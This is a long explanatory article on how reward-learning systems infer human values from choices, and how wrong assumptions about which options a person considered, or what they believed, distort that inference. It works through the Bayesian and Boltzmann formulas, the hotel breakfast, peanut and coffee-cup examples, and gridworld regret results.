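# Errors in Reward Learning About What a Person Considered and What They Believed

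## How values are inferred from choices, and where the inference can fail

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program works out what a person values from what the person does. The program produces a reward function, which represents those values by giving higher numbers to outcomes that are better for the person. Engineers want to learn reward functions from behavior because they are often hard to write by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where the reward can simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious formula. They also describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application so far. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills,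 safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Inferring a person's values from their choices requires assumptions about the person, including which options they were choosing among and what they thought each option would lead to. If either of these assumptions is wrong, the learner may attribute a choice to the person's values when it really resulted from a missing alternative or a mistaken belief. A mismatch between what a learner assumes and how the data came about is called misspecification.

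### Choices over time

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The model has a set of states (for a driver, the possible positions and headings of the car) and a set of actions (turn the wheel, brake). Its transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 gives less weight to later rewards. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Someone who follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states they pass through and actions they take.

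In reinforcement learning, a computer uses a known reward function to look for a good policy by trial and error. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines its task as finding the reward function that best explains observed behavior, given the rest of the decision process. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived, largely independently, at the same formula for the probability of a choice.

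Even perfect data about a person's choices may not determine their reward function. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits anything a person does, because it makes every behavior optimal. Ng and Russell noticed this in early work on the problem. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. Misspecification is a separate and arguably worse problem than poor identifiability, because it can leave the learner confident in a wrong reward function rather than undecided among too many candidates.

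### Bayes' rule for rewards

One way to live with the ambiguity is to keep a probability for every candidate reward function and to revise these probabilities after each observed choice. Suppose a person picks option c from a set of options C. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a candidate R in light of that choice:

P(R | c) ∝ P(R) × [ exp(β · Q(c; R)) / Σ exp(β · Q(c′; R)) ], where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

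Here Q(c; R) is the value of option c to someone whose reward function is R. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total over all candidates gives probabilities that sum to 1.

P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to each reward function R before it sees any choices. The learner chooses only among the reward functions it can represent, which are called its feature class. In a typical class, each reward function is a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures one feature of the situation, such as travel time or price, and the learner has to find only the weights w. A reward function outside the class has, in effect, a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

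The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would choose c. It expresses the behavior model, which is the learner's assumption about how a person's values turn into choices. This formula uses Boltzmann choice, where the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β times its value). β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one.

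The two disciplines interpret the formula differently, though it gives the same probabilities in both. In the economists' version, Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose the option that is best for them, but their choices look partly random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes a direct preference for varied action, represented by an entropy term in the reward.

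The likelihood depends on two further assumptions. One concerns the set C, which the denominator sums over. For example, a hotel guest chooses porridge at breakfast, and the learner assigns equal prior probability to two candidate reward functions. An egg lover would value eggs at 3, porridge at 2 and toast at 0, while a porridge lover would value porridge at 3, eggs at 2 and toast at 0. With β = 1 and all three dishes in C, an egg lover would choose porridge 26 percent of the time and a porridge lover 71 percent, so the learner becomes 73 percent sure that the guest is a porridge lover.

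But suppose the eggs had run out before the guest arrived. With only porridge and toast in C, the two probabilities become 88 and 95 percent, and the learner should be only 52 percent sure. The guest makes the same choice in both calculations, so the whole error in this example comes from the difference between the true choice set (the options the guest actually considered or could have taken) and the assumed choice set (the options the learner puts into the denominator).

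The other assumption is hidden in Q. An action has value partly because of where it leads, so nobody can compute its value without some view of the dynamics:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where the sum runs over every possible next state s′.

In this formula, s is the current state, a the action, γ the discount factor, T the transition function and V(s′) the value of the next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of this equation and puts the resulting values directly into the Boltzmann formula. A learner with the wrong T therefore gets the wrong values for the options under each candidate reward function, and so the wrong likelihoods, even if its model of how people choose based on those values is correct.

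### Reward-rational choice

Choosing a dish is a plain case of picking from a set. Pushing a robot's arm aside or telling it to avoid the rug looks less like one, as does much of what people do around robots. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a framework that treats many such signals as choices of the same kind. To interpret a signal, the learner needs a choice set, as before, and also a grounding function, which maps each piece of feedback to the trajectories it stands for. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, not sentences or pushes. The Boltzmann formula then applies as usual. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person settles, on average, for something close enough to the best.

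Comparisons are the easy case. The robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks the better one. The choice set is explicit because it consists of the two trajectories shown, and the grounding function maps each option to itself.

Demonstrations also need no special grounding. When a person steers a robot arm through a task, the trajectory they produce is the option they chose. Their choice set, however, is implicit. The usual assumption is that they chose among all the trajectories they could have demonstrated, though nobody showed them these options.

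Switching a robot off shows why the grounding function is named separately in the framework. The person can press the off button or do nothing. The grounding function maps pressing the button to the robot's trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still, and it maps doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The learner can therefore conclude from one press that the person preferred the robot to halt.

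The options a person rejects can reveal a good deal about what they want. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. That would be a poor reading, because a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. This reasoning works only if "stay put" was among the things the person might have said. Demonstrations are informative for the same reason. In the paper's small, illustrative grid world, fewer reward functions are compatible with a demonstration than with a comparison, because the person giving the demonstration is assumed to have rejected so many alternatives. If they never considered most of those alternatives, some of the conclusions have no basis. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that an implicit set of options is risky because the learner does not observe it and may get it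 wrong.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the framework for demonstrations, comparisons and off-switch feedback. But the framework has no general way to represent a person's beliefs. The designer decides what each piece of feedback stands for, and its definition doesn't require this to match what the person had in mind. Punishment is a partial exception. Studies had found that people reward and punish a robot according to how it does relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues let a punishment stand for the trajectory the person had expected.

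### Real, believed and assumed dynamics

Back at the hotel, the guest steps into the shower and turns the tap to the left. That gives hot water in most bathrooms, but the plumber swapped the pipes in this one, so the guest gets cold water.

This example involves three sets of dynamics. The real dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead to next states, and here turning the tap left gives cold water. The believed dynamics are the probabilities the person uses to plan, and the guest believed that turning it left gives hot water. The assumed dynamics are the ones the learner attributes to the guest when it interprets the turn of the tap.

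Suppose the learner considers a guest equally likely to prefer hot or cold showers, with a value of 1 for the preferred temperature, 0 for the other, and β = 2. If the learner knows the pipes are swapped and assumes the guest knows too, it becomes 88 percent sure that the guest likes cold showers. If it correctly models what the guest believes, it becomes 88 percent sure that the guest likes hot showers. The first error comes from combining accurate knowledge of the plumbing with the assumption that the guest shares it, so a learner that didn't know about the swap either would have got the right answer.

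A sensible prior helps for a while, but more data of this sort make the mistake worse. If the learner starts out 95 percent sure that people like hot showers, one such morning raises the probability that they like cold ones to only 28 percent. A second morning, in another bathroom with the same fault that the guest doesn't know about, raises it to 74 percent.

Herman and colleagues treat the person's beliefs about the dynamics as separate from the real dynamics. From demonstrations alone, their method estimates both, together with the person's reward function. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the reward function and the believed dynamics, and next-state probabilities, which depend only on the real dynamics. The learner can therefore learn about the pipes from the cold water, and about what the guest wants from the turn of the tap if it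 has the guest's beliefs right. At the time, Herman and colleagues knew of no study of how robust inverse reinforcement learning is to a wrong transition model, although most methods took the dynamics as given or estimated them from the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust list the person's beliefs about transitions among the things that a structural model in economics tries to recover, along with the reward function and the discount factor.

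### Ways of sorting the errors

Using Bayes' rule, errors in the inference can be divided into those in the behavior model, the prior and the feature class. This division is a useful reading of the formula but not an established standard, and the categories overlap. For instance, choosing a feature class amounts to choosing which reward functions have a prior above zero.

Published work comes close to this division without quite adopting it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis around the behavioral model, the assumed relation between a reward function and a policy. They discuss the learner's inductive bias, assumptions about the true reward, and a restricted space of reward functions in separate appendices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how robots should choose their queries, separates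 methods that model the human more richly from methods in which the robot checks how well its own hypothesis space accounts for what the human did, which resembles the line between behavior model and feature class. Arora and Doshi draw the line differently. They count the state space, the action space and the transition probabilities as the learner's prior domain knowledge, although in Bayes' rule the actions and transitions enter through the likelihood. They use "prior" to mean everything the learner has before the data arrive, which includes much more than P(R).

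*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes misspecification as a misalignment between the real human and the learner's assumptions about the human. It lists errors that earlier researchers had studied, including errors about the space of possible rewards, about the person's model of the dynamics, and about pedagogy, meaning how far the person is trying to teach rather than just complete the task. The paper adds errors about the choice set, which in its simulations could lead the learner to infer the opposite of the truth.

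This list covers the three-part division unevenly. The space of rewards corresponds to the feature class, the prior over rewards does not appear, and the remaining entries all affect the likelihood. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups pedagogy and choice sets under a misspecified model of human feedback, which is roughly the behavior model. The survey also reports Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan's finding that a learner who mistakes a person simply doing the task for a teacher always does worse than one who mistakes a teacher for a person simply doing the task.

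In February 2017, before any of these lists appeared, Steinhardt and Evans published *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, an essay about what a learner might misunderstand in the person it observes. They first discussed mistakes about which actions are available to the person. If the learner believes that someone could have done something they were unable to do, it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it. This is the missing-eggs problem, which Freedman and colleagues named three years later.

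A learner can misread a choice if it is wrong about what the person believed. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they had full knowledge concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe in it, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. Each explanation implies something different about what they want, and taking the pill is consistent with all of them.

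The essay also includes a small simulation that does not concern options or beliefs. A woman named Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. She knows what she can do and what will follow, but she gives extra weight to the present. After watching her wait for six days, a learner that allows only for random slips around optimal behavior is very confident that she does not care about the task. A learner that allows for this kind of procrastination never becomes confident of that. The first learner's error is in its model of behavior, which misses how Alice weighs her options. The café visitor, by contrast, was wrong about what an option would bring.

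Steinhardt and Evans also explain why such errors can go unnoticed. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person simply enjoys dull work predicts their behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small mistakes elsewhere may well predict less accurately. A learner trained only to predict behavior could therefore infer the wrong values. These examples are mostly thought experiments, so they show that the errors are possible but not how common or large they are.

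Better modeling will reduce the errors but is unlikely to remove them. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology, so any practical behavior model will be somewhat wrong. For mistaken choice sets and mistaken beliefs, it remains to ask how each distorts the values the learner infers, and whether each belongs under the behavior model, the prior, the feature class, or somewhere else.

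## Wrong assumptions about which options a person considered: a gridworld experiment

A supermarket sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

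The cheap packet was on the shelf, and the shopper could have bought it. But they never compared it with the one they bought, so the purchase is no evidence about which of the two they would prefer. Freedman and colleagues begin their paper with this example, then use simulations to find out when mistakes about which options a person considered matter.

The robot can even count a purchase as evidence against the shopper's real values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flashy packet is worth 1 to the shopper, the cheap packet 3, and leaving without peanuts 0. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the shopper has these values or that the shopper has exactly the opposite ones (−1, −3 and 0). It assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. The shopper hasn't seen the cheap packet and buys the flashy one rather than leave with nothing.

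If the learner knows that these were the two options, it calculates the probability of the purchase as follows:

- under the true values, e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73
- under the opposite values, e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27

The two hypotheses started out level, so the learner's belief in the true values rises from 0.5 to 0.73. But suppose it thinks the shopper was choosing between the two packets:

- under the true values, e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.12
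- under the opposite values, e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88

The probability it assigns to the true values now falls to 0.12. The prior was uniform and one of the hypotheses was exactly right, so the reversal comes entirely from including the wrong alternative in the denominator.

### Five ways the choice sets can differ

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by where the best option is and how the two choice sets overlap. The best option is the one with the highest true value in either set. The class code begins with A if the best option is in both sets and with B if it is only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set only leaves out options from the true set, 2 if it only adds options, and 3 if it does both.

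The hotel breakfast gives an example of each class. The guest is an egg lover, who likes eggs best, then porridge, then toast.

| Class | Dishes available to the guest | Dishes the learner assumes | Guest's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | eggs, porridge, toast | eggs, porridge | eggs |
| A2 | eggs, porridge | eggs, porridge, toast | eggs |
| A3 | eggs, porridge | eggs, toast | eggs |
| B2 | porridge, toast | eggs, porridge, toast | porridge |
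| B3 | porridge, toast | eggs, porridge | porridge |

There is no B1, because an assumed set that lies entirely inside the true set can't contain an option the true set lacks.

A1 could arise when a person is more versatile than the robot's designer expected. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, an online walk-through of the paper, gives an example in which a person considers only paths without diagonal moves, but the robot assumes they also considered paths with them. This is an example of B2 as long as the best path includes a diagonal move.

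The classification leaves out every case in which the person chooses something outside the assumed set. If the robot assumes there were no eggs and then sees the guest eating eggs, the robot can detect its error. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default behavior.

For the same reason, the experiment leaves out all cases where the best option is in the true set but not the assumed set. This is reasonable for the simulated person, who always takes the best option and so always exposes the error. But a real person who loves eggs sometimes has porridge. If porridge is in the assumed set, that choice gives the learner no reason to suspect an error, so some of the omitted errors would go unnoticed with real people.

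### The design of the simulations

The experiment uses four gridworlds, which are simulated maps made of squares, each 20 squares by 20. A robot starts in the upper left corner and moves one square at a time, straight or diagonally, and every move works as intended. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal in the lower right corner or after 35 steps. Each square has a lava level between 0 and 1.

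The reward function is a weighted sum of the lava on the path, reaching the goal, and the number of steps the robot stays alive. The learner is given the goal's weight, which is 2, and infers the other two weights from a uniform prior that includes their true values. The prior, the feature class and the dynamics are all correct.

To create the choice sets, Freedman and colleagues collected every path that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward function. For each class and each map, they drew six random pairs of subsets from this collection, with one subset in each pair as the true choice set and the other as the assumed one. They skipped duplicate pairs and pairs in which the person's choice fell outside the assumed set. This gave 24 runs per class.

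In each run, the simulated person demonstrates the path with the highest true reward in the true choice set. The learner interprets this demonstration twice, once using the true set and once using the assumed set, producing two beliefs about the weights. For each belief, the program averages the candidate reward functions according to their probabilities, finds the best path under this average, and scores that path by the true reward function.

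Regret is the learner's score with the true choice set minus its score with the assumed one. The learner may not take the best possible path even when it knows the true choice set, so regret can be negative. Negative regret means the learner did better with the wrong choice set than with the right one.

### Usually harmless, occasionally very costly

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Confidence compared with using the true choice set |
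|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | higher |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | lower |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | tends to be higher |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | lower |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | no clear direction |

The median regret is 0 in every class. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that the wrong choice set often changed the learner's belief too little to change its plan.

The worst run in B3 had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. This is a very large loss, since reaching the goal is worth only 2. That run accounts for half of all the regret in B3, and without it the mean would be about 1.07. B3 errors are therefore better described as occasionally disastrous than as producing a regret of about 2 each time.

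The means of the other classes are hard to tell apart. With 24 runs and a standard deviation of 0.49, the standard error for A1 and A2 is about 0.1, more than twice the size of their means. B2's mean of 0.228 is about 1.7 standard errors above zero, which is only suggestive. The published quartiles for A1 and A2 can't help, because the lower quartile is larger than the upper one for both classes, so at least one quartile in each pair must be a misprint.

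### Too confident or not confident enough

The experiment also measured how a wrong choice set affects the learner's confidence. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. The entropy change is the entropy of the belief based on the true choice set minus that of the belief based on the assumed one. It is positive when the wrong choice set made the learner overconfident and negative when it made the learner underconfident.

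These results are clearer than those for regret. The mean entropy change was 0.256 in A1 and −0.256 in A2, with a standard deviation of 0.23. So assuming too few options made the learner overconfident, and assuming too many made it underconfident. The median change was positive in A3 and negative in B2. The middle half of the B3 results overlapped with those of all the other classes.

It isn't obvious why assuming that the person considered more options should make the learner less confident. The online walk-through suggests this is because the learner has more alternatives to keep in mind. But in Jeon and colleagues' grid world, a choice was more informative when the person had rejected more options.

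Wrongly adding an option can raise or lower the learner's confidence. When the shopper picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0, a learner that considers only those two options correctly reaches a belief of 0.73 in the true values. If the learner wrongly adds a third option that is also worth 0, the belief rises to 0.79. If the extra option is worth 0.9, it falls to 0.68. Rejecting a clearly worse option is stronger evidence of what the person likes than rejecting one that is nearly as good, which could easily happen by chance. Every path in the gridworld collection is optimal for some candidate reward function, so many of them may be nearly as good as the chosen path. This would explain the lower confidence in A2, although Freedman and colleagues did not test it.

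Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe the same effect for paths that resemble each other. A Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many similar alternatives, and too much from one that has few. They also tested how people choose among such paths in an online study with 77 usable participants. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 percent went left. A second group saw two additional paths on the right, both similar to the original right-hand path. Because the Boltzmann formula treats these as separate options, it predicted that only 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did.

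The participants in this study could see all the options, and the researchers knew exactly what those options were. The formula still predicted badly because it counted three nearly identical paths separately, which made going right seem more likely than it was. So a Boltzmann learner can make errors even with a complete and accurate list of options if many of the options are near-duplicates.

Entropy is a limited measure of error because it does not depend on which candidate the learner favors. If the learner in the peanut example had ended up with a belief of 0.27 in the true values instead of 0.73, the entropy change would have been zero.

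One more run shows how a belief can be both underconfident and badly wrong. Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a plausible human bias instead of drawing the choice sets at random. People often use "goal" to mean the end of something, so this person considers only paths that end at the goal. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that the person considered every path that is optimal for some candidate reward function.

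In this fifth gridworld, one such path avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person doesn't think of it and demonstrates a long route that crosses lava and ends at the goal. The learner treats this as a deliberate rejection of the lava-free path. Although the assumed set differed from the true one by only one path, the regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average, and the entropy change was −0.614. This single run on a specially chosen map shows that a small and natural misunderstanding can lead to high regret, but it cannot show how often this happens.

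### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains why. They prove that the average regret is zero when two conditions hold. First, the random process that produces the choice sets is symmetric: for any two sets X and Y, the case where X is the true set and Y the assumed one is as likely as the reverse. Second, the person chooses the same option from X as from Y.

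The proof is short. Let c be the option the person chooses, and let G(X, c) be the true reward the learner earns if it interprets c as a choice from X. If X is the true set and Y is the assumed set, then

Regret(X, Y) = G(X, c) − G(Y, c).

Now exchange the sets, so that Y is the true one and X the assumed one. Because the person still chooses c,

Regret(Y, X) = G(Y, c) − G(X, c) = −Regret(X, Y).

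The two arrangements are equally likely, so an equal gain offsets every loss, and the average is zero. The same argument applies to the entropy change.

Exchanging the two sets in an A1 error produces an A2 error. The best option is in both sets, so a person who always picks the best option makes the same choice either way. The published figures for the two classes match to every decimal place, except that their signs are opposite. Independent random draws are unlikely to produce such a match, so the A2 runs were presumably the A1 runs with the sets exchanged. If so, A2's average gain of 0.04 is just A1's average loss of 0.04 with the sign reversed, and not a separate finding.

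The theorem should also apply to A3, since exchanging the sets gives another A3 error. The mean regret of −0.001 fits this well, but the entropy results fit less well. Under the theorem's conditions, over- and underconfidence should be equally common in A3, but overconfidence was more common in the 24 runs. This might be chance, given so few runs, or the sampling might have produced one arrangement more often than the other.

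The second condition, that the person would make the same choice from either set, is strong. The peanut shopper doesn't meet it, because they buy the flashy packet when the only alternative is nothing, but would have bought the cheap one if they had noticed both. Every B error also fails the condition, since the assumed set contains something better than what the person chose. The theorem therefore covers only cases in which the learner is wrong about options that wouldn't have changed the person's choice.

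People whose choices vary don't strictly meet the condition even in the A classes. An egg lover who follows the Boltzmann formula chooses eggs over porridge 73 percent of the time, but chooses eggs only 71 percent of the time if there is also toast. Because of this small difference, the gains and losses no longer cancel exactly.

The symmetry condition is also unlikely to hold in practice. A designer who assumes that people consider every possible path will always make the assumed set too large, so the errors will not cancel out.

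### A benchmark that is also wrong

The simulated person always chooses the best available option, but the learner uses the Boltzmann formula, which allows for mistakes. Freedman and colleagues call the belief based on the true choice set "correct", but it still rests on a wrong model of how this person chooses. The error would be small if β were high, because mistakes would then be very rare, but the paper doesn't give the value used in the experiment.

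This affects how to interpret the finding that some errors help. Suppose the peanut shopper never makes a mistake. Someone with the opposite values would then have left the store without peanuts, so the purchase should make the learner certain of the true values. The belief of 0.73, which the learner reaches with the correct set of options, is therefore far too cautious. When the learner wrongly includes an extra option worth 0, its belief rises to 0.79, which is closer to the truth because the error about the options partly offsets the error of assuming that shoppers choose by the Boltzmann formula. If shoppers did choose by that formula, 0.73 would be right and 0.79 would be overconfident.

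More generally, suppose that people follow the Boltzmann formula and that each reward function is as common among them as the prior assumes. Then acting on the belief based on the true choice set earns at least as much true reward on average as acting on any other interpretation of the same choices. A wrong choice set could still help by luck in a particular case, but its average regret could not be negative. A negative average, if it is more than noise, is therefore a sign that something else in the model is also wrong.

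Freedman and colleagues mention that regret could be negative if the wrong choice set makes the learner more confident in the true reward function. That may explain some individual runs, but it does not fit A2 as a whole, where the wrong choice set usually made the learner less confident. The effect is also well within the noise, so there is little reason to think that assuming too many options helps in general.

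The learner expected mistakes from a person who made none, but this mismatch may not have hurt its performance much. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran gridworld simulations in which the learner's β differed from the person's. Overestimating the person's reliability made the learner's inferences much worse, while underestimating it did little damage.

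They also argue that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function will be among those that fit best, whatever β the learner assumes. The argument doesn't work as stated, because it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. For example, with β = 1, doubling all the shopper's values raises the probability of the purchase from 0.73 to 0.88, so the doubled values fit better than the true ones. Their simulation results don't depend on this argument.

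### How a choice comes to mean its opposite

B3 can reverse the inference because the person's choice may be the worst option in the assumed set. In the peanut calculation, the learner assumes the shopper considered both the flashy packet and the cheap one, and the shopper took the worse of the two by their true values. Reversing those values would make the chosen packet the better option and explain the purchase, whereas the true values make the purchase look like a serious mistake.

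Ghosal and colleagues give a formula for how strongly an apparent mistake counts against the true reward function. The likelihood of the choice under the true values is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one. They were writing about real human mistakes, but a learner cannot distinguish a mistake from a choice by someone who never saw the better option. In the peanut example the gap is 2, so with β = 1 the likelihood can't exceed 0.14. Expecting people to choose more reliably, which means using a higher β, makes this kind of error worse. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the learner's belief in the true values from 0.12 to 0.02.

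In B2, the assumed set includes everything the person actually considered. If they considered at least two options of different value and picked the better one, the assumed set also contains an option worse than their choice. Reversing their values would rank that option above their choice, so the reversed values no longer explain the choice perfectly.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who can choose only between two bad paths. The person dislikes both lava and extra steps, and picks the path with slightly less lava, although it is longer. In their B2 example, the assumed set contains both of these paths and some shorter ones that cross just as much lava as the chosen path. The learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long paths. In the B3 example, the chosen path is the longest in the assumed set and has the most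 lava, so the learner infers that the person likes both lava and long paths, although they dislike both. The goal's weight can't be reversed in this way because it is fixed at 2.

B2 offers less protection when the learner has few hypotheses. Suppose it knows that the peanut shopper could have left with nothing but also thinks they saw the cheap packet. It then assigns the true values a probability of 0.31, which is better than 0.12, but it still considers the opposite values more likely. Neither of its two hypotheses explains the purchase well, and the true one does so less well. With more hypotheses, it could have found one that got some of the shopper's values right, as it did with lava in the gridworld.

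The rule has an exception when the person considered only one option. Nothing in the true set is then worse than their choice, and B2 can reverse the inference just as B3 does. The correct belief is 0.5, because a choice from a single option provides no information, but a learner that assumes the shopper saw both packets still ends up at 0.12.

The shopper in the original peanut example noticed one packet and bought it, which is the single-option case that the online walk-through dismisses as special and impractical. Anyone who takes the first acceptable thing they see is in a similar position.

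### Should the learner assume a large choice set?

Freedman and colleagues cautiously recommend that designers make the assumed choice set large, which makes B3 errors less likely and A2 errors more likely. If the assumed set contains everything the person might have considered, B3 is impossible and only A2 and B2 remain.

That is a good reason to prefer a large set if the main aim is to avoid disasters. But B2 errors remain, and they had a higher average regret than any of the A classes. In the run with the person who considered only paths ending at the goal, the learner assumed a large set, as the advice recommends. So did the robot in the peanut example, which went wrong by assuming the shopper had considered an option they never noticed. The case for a large set also rests partly on A2's negative average regret, which is weak evidence for the reasons above. Work on demonstrations that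 people are physically unable to give leads to the opposite advice, which is to assume a small set.

The robot could also look for combinations of choice and choice set that seem unrealistic, then ask the person what they had considered. In the supermarket, it would ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper packet. Freedman and colleagues suggest this approach but leave the design of such a procedure to future work.

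They also acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic, and they planned to base later sets on human biases. The average regret in each class depends on which sets the random process produces. People overlook options for reasons, such as dull packaging or the everyday meaning of a word, so they may miss the best option more or less often than they would if their choice sets were random. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much regret each class would cause outside the simulation, for example among real consumers, whose choice sets economists have tried to estimate. The maps are also very simple, and the experiment tested only demonstrations.

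Random draws resemble real practice, at least for the assumed set. A robot arm can follow so many paths that no computer can add them all up in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so engineers usually use a random sample. Bobu and colleagues studied the effects of this sampling with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. They interpreted each demonstration using ten different random samples of 10 to 1,000 paths each.

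With small samples, the Boltzmann learner's confidence could vary greatly between samples, even for the same demonstration. With samples of up to 100 paths in the laptop task, the researchers' own method, which gives less weight to paths that resemble many others, was more consistent. With 300 or more, the two methods did about equally well. When they combined the demonstrations of all 12 people, the Boltzmann learner was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the study could measure only whether the inferences agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

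The wider problem of choice set misspecification was still open four years after the gridworld experiment. In April 2024, Freedman gave a talk at Stanford about learning from human feedback and her new method for choosing which of several human teachers to ask. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group where she was a doctoral student, summarized the talk in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection* (2024), which listed choice set misspecification among the issues that still needed work.

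## Overestimating or underestimating what a person is able to show a robot

A person with limited hand movement wants an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. They teach the arm by steering it with a joystick, but it has many joints to coordinate, and the best they can do is keep the cup from turning over completely. Every demonstration spills coffee. If the learner assumes the person could have shown it any trajectory, it infers that they wanted to spill, because most of the alternatives would have spilled less.

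*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses the coffee task to argue that robots should expect less of their teachers. Unlike the peanut shopper, who overlooked the better option, the user in the coffee task knows what a better demonstration would look like but can't produce one. This problem is common for people with physical disabilities and anyone new to the controls. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person's choice set includes every trajectory the robot could follow. Jonnavittula and Losey instead recommend assuming that people could only have given demonstrations similar to, or simpler than, the ones they gave.

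The choice of assumed set can reverse the learner's conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are five possible trajectories, which spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the coffee. Their rewards are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a user who wants the cup upright, and 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one who wants to spill. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the two goals and uses β = 1. The user wants the cup upright but can only produce the trajectories that spill 75 or 100 percent, and spills 75 percent in each of three demonstrations. If the assumed set contains all five trajectories, the learner calculates a 99.8 percent probability that the user wants to spill. If it contains only the two that the user can produce, the learner calculates a 95 percent probability that the user wants the cup upright.

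### Generating simpler alternatives

A robot doesn't know what its user can do, so it has to build the smaller set from the demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's program starts with the demonstrations themselves and adds alternatives of three kinds:

- Noisy deformations are small random changes to the path, as if the user's hand had slipped. The program computes ξ′ = ξ + Aσ, where ξ is the demonstrated trajectory, σ is random noise and A determines the shape of the change.
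- Sparse inputs produce a similar path with less steering. The program looks for the joystick inputs U that minimize ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁², where g(U) is the trajectory that results from U. The first term measures the distance from the demonstration, the second measures the total amount of input, and λ sets the balance between them.
- Consistent inputs produce a similar path with fewer changes of direction on the joystick. The program minimizes ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², where uᵗ is the input at time t.

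The learner then applies Bayes' rule as usual, but the denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes only the demonstrations and these alternatives. For N demonstrations, the rule is

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(β · Σ R(ξ)) / [ Σ exp(β · R(ξ′)) ]ᴺ,

where the upper sum runs over the demonstrations and the lower one over the assumed set. In the coffee task, a lazier or clumsier version of the user's path tends to tip the cup further. The demonstration therefore keeps the cup more upright than its alternatives do, and the learner infers that the user cares about this.

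The method depends on the alternatives being worse than the demonstration, but none of the three procedures ensures this. A random deformation may tilt the cup less than the demonstration did. The user may also have been unable to produce some of the alternatives, since someone with a tremor may find it harder to hold a joystick steady than to keep moving it. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the settings need tuning, which may depend on the environment.

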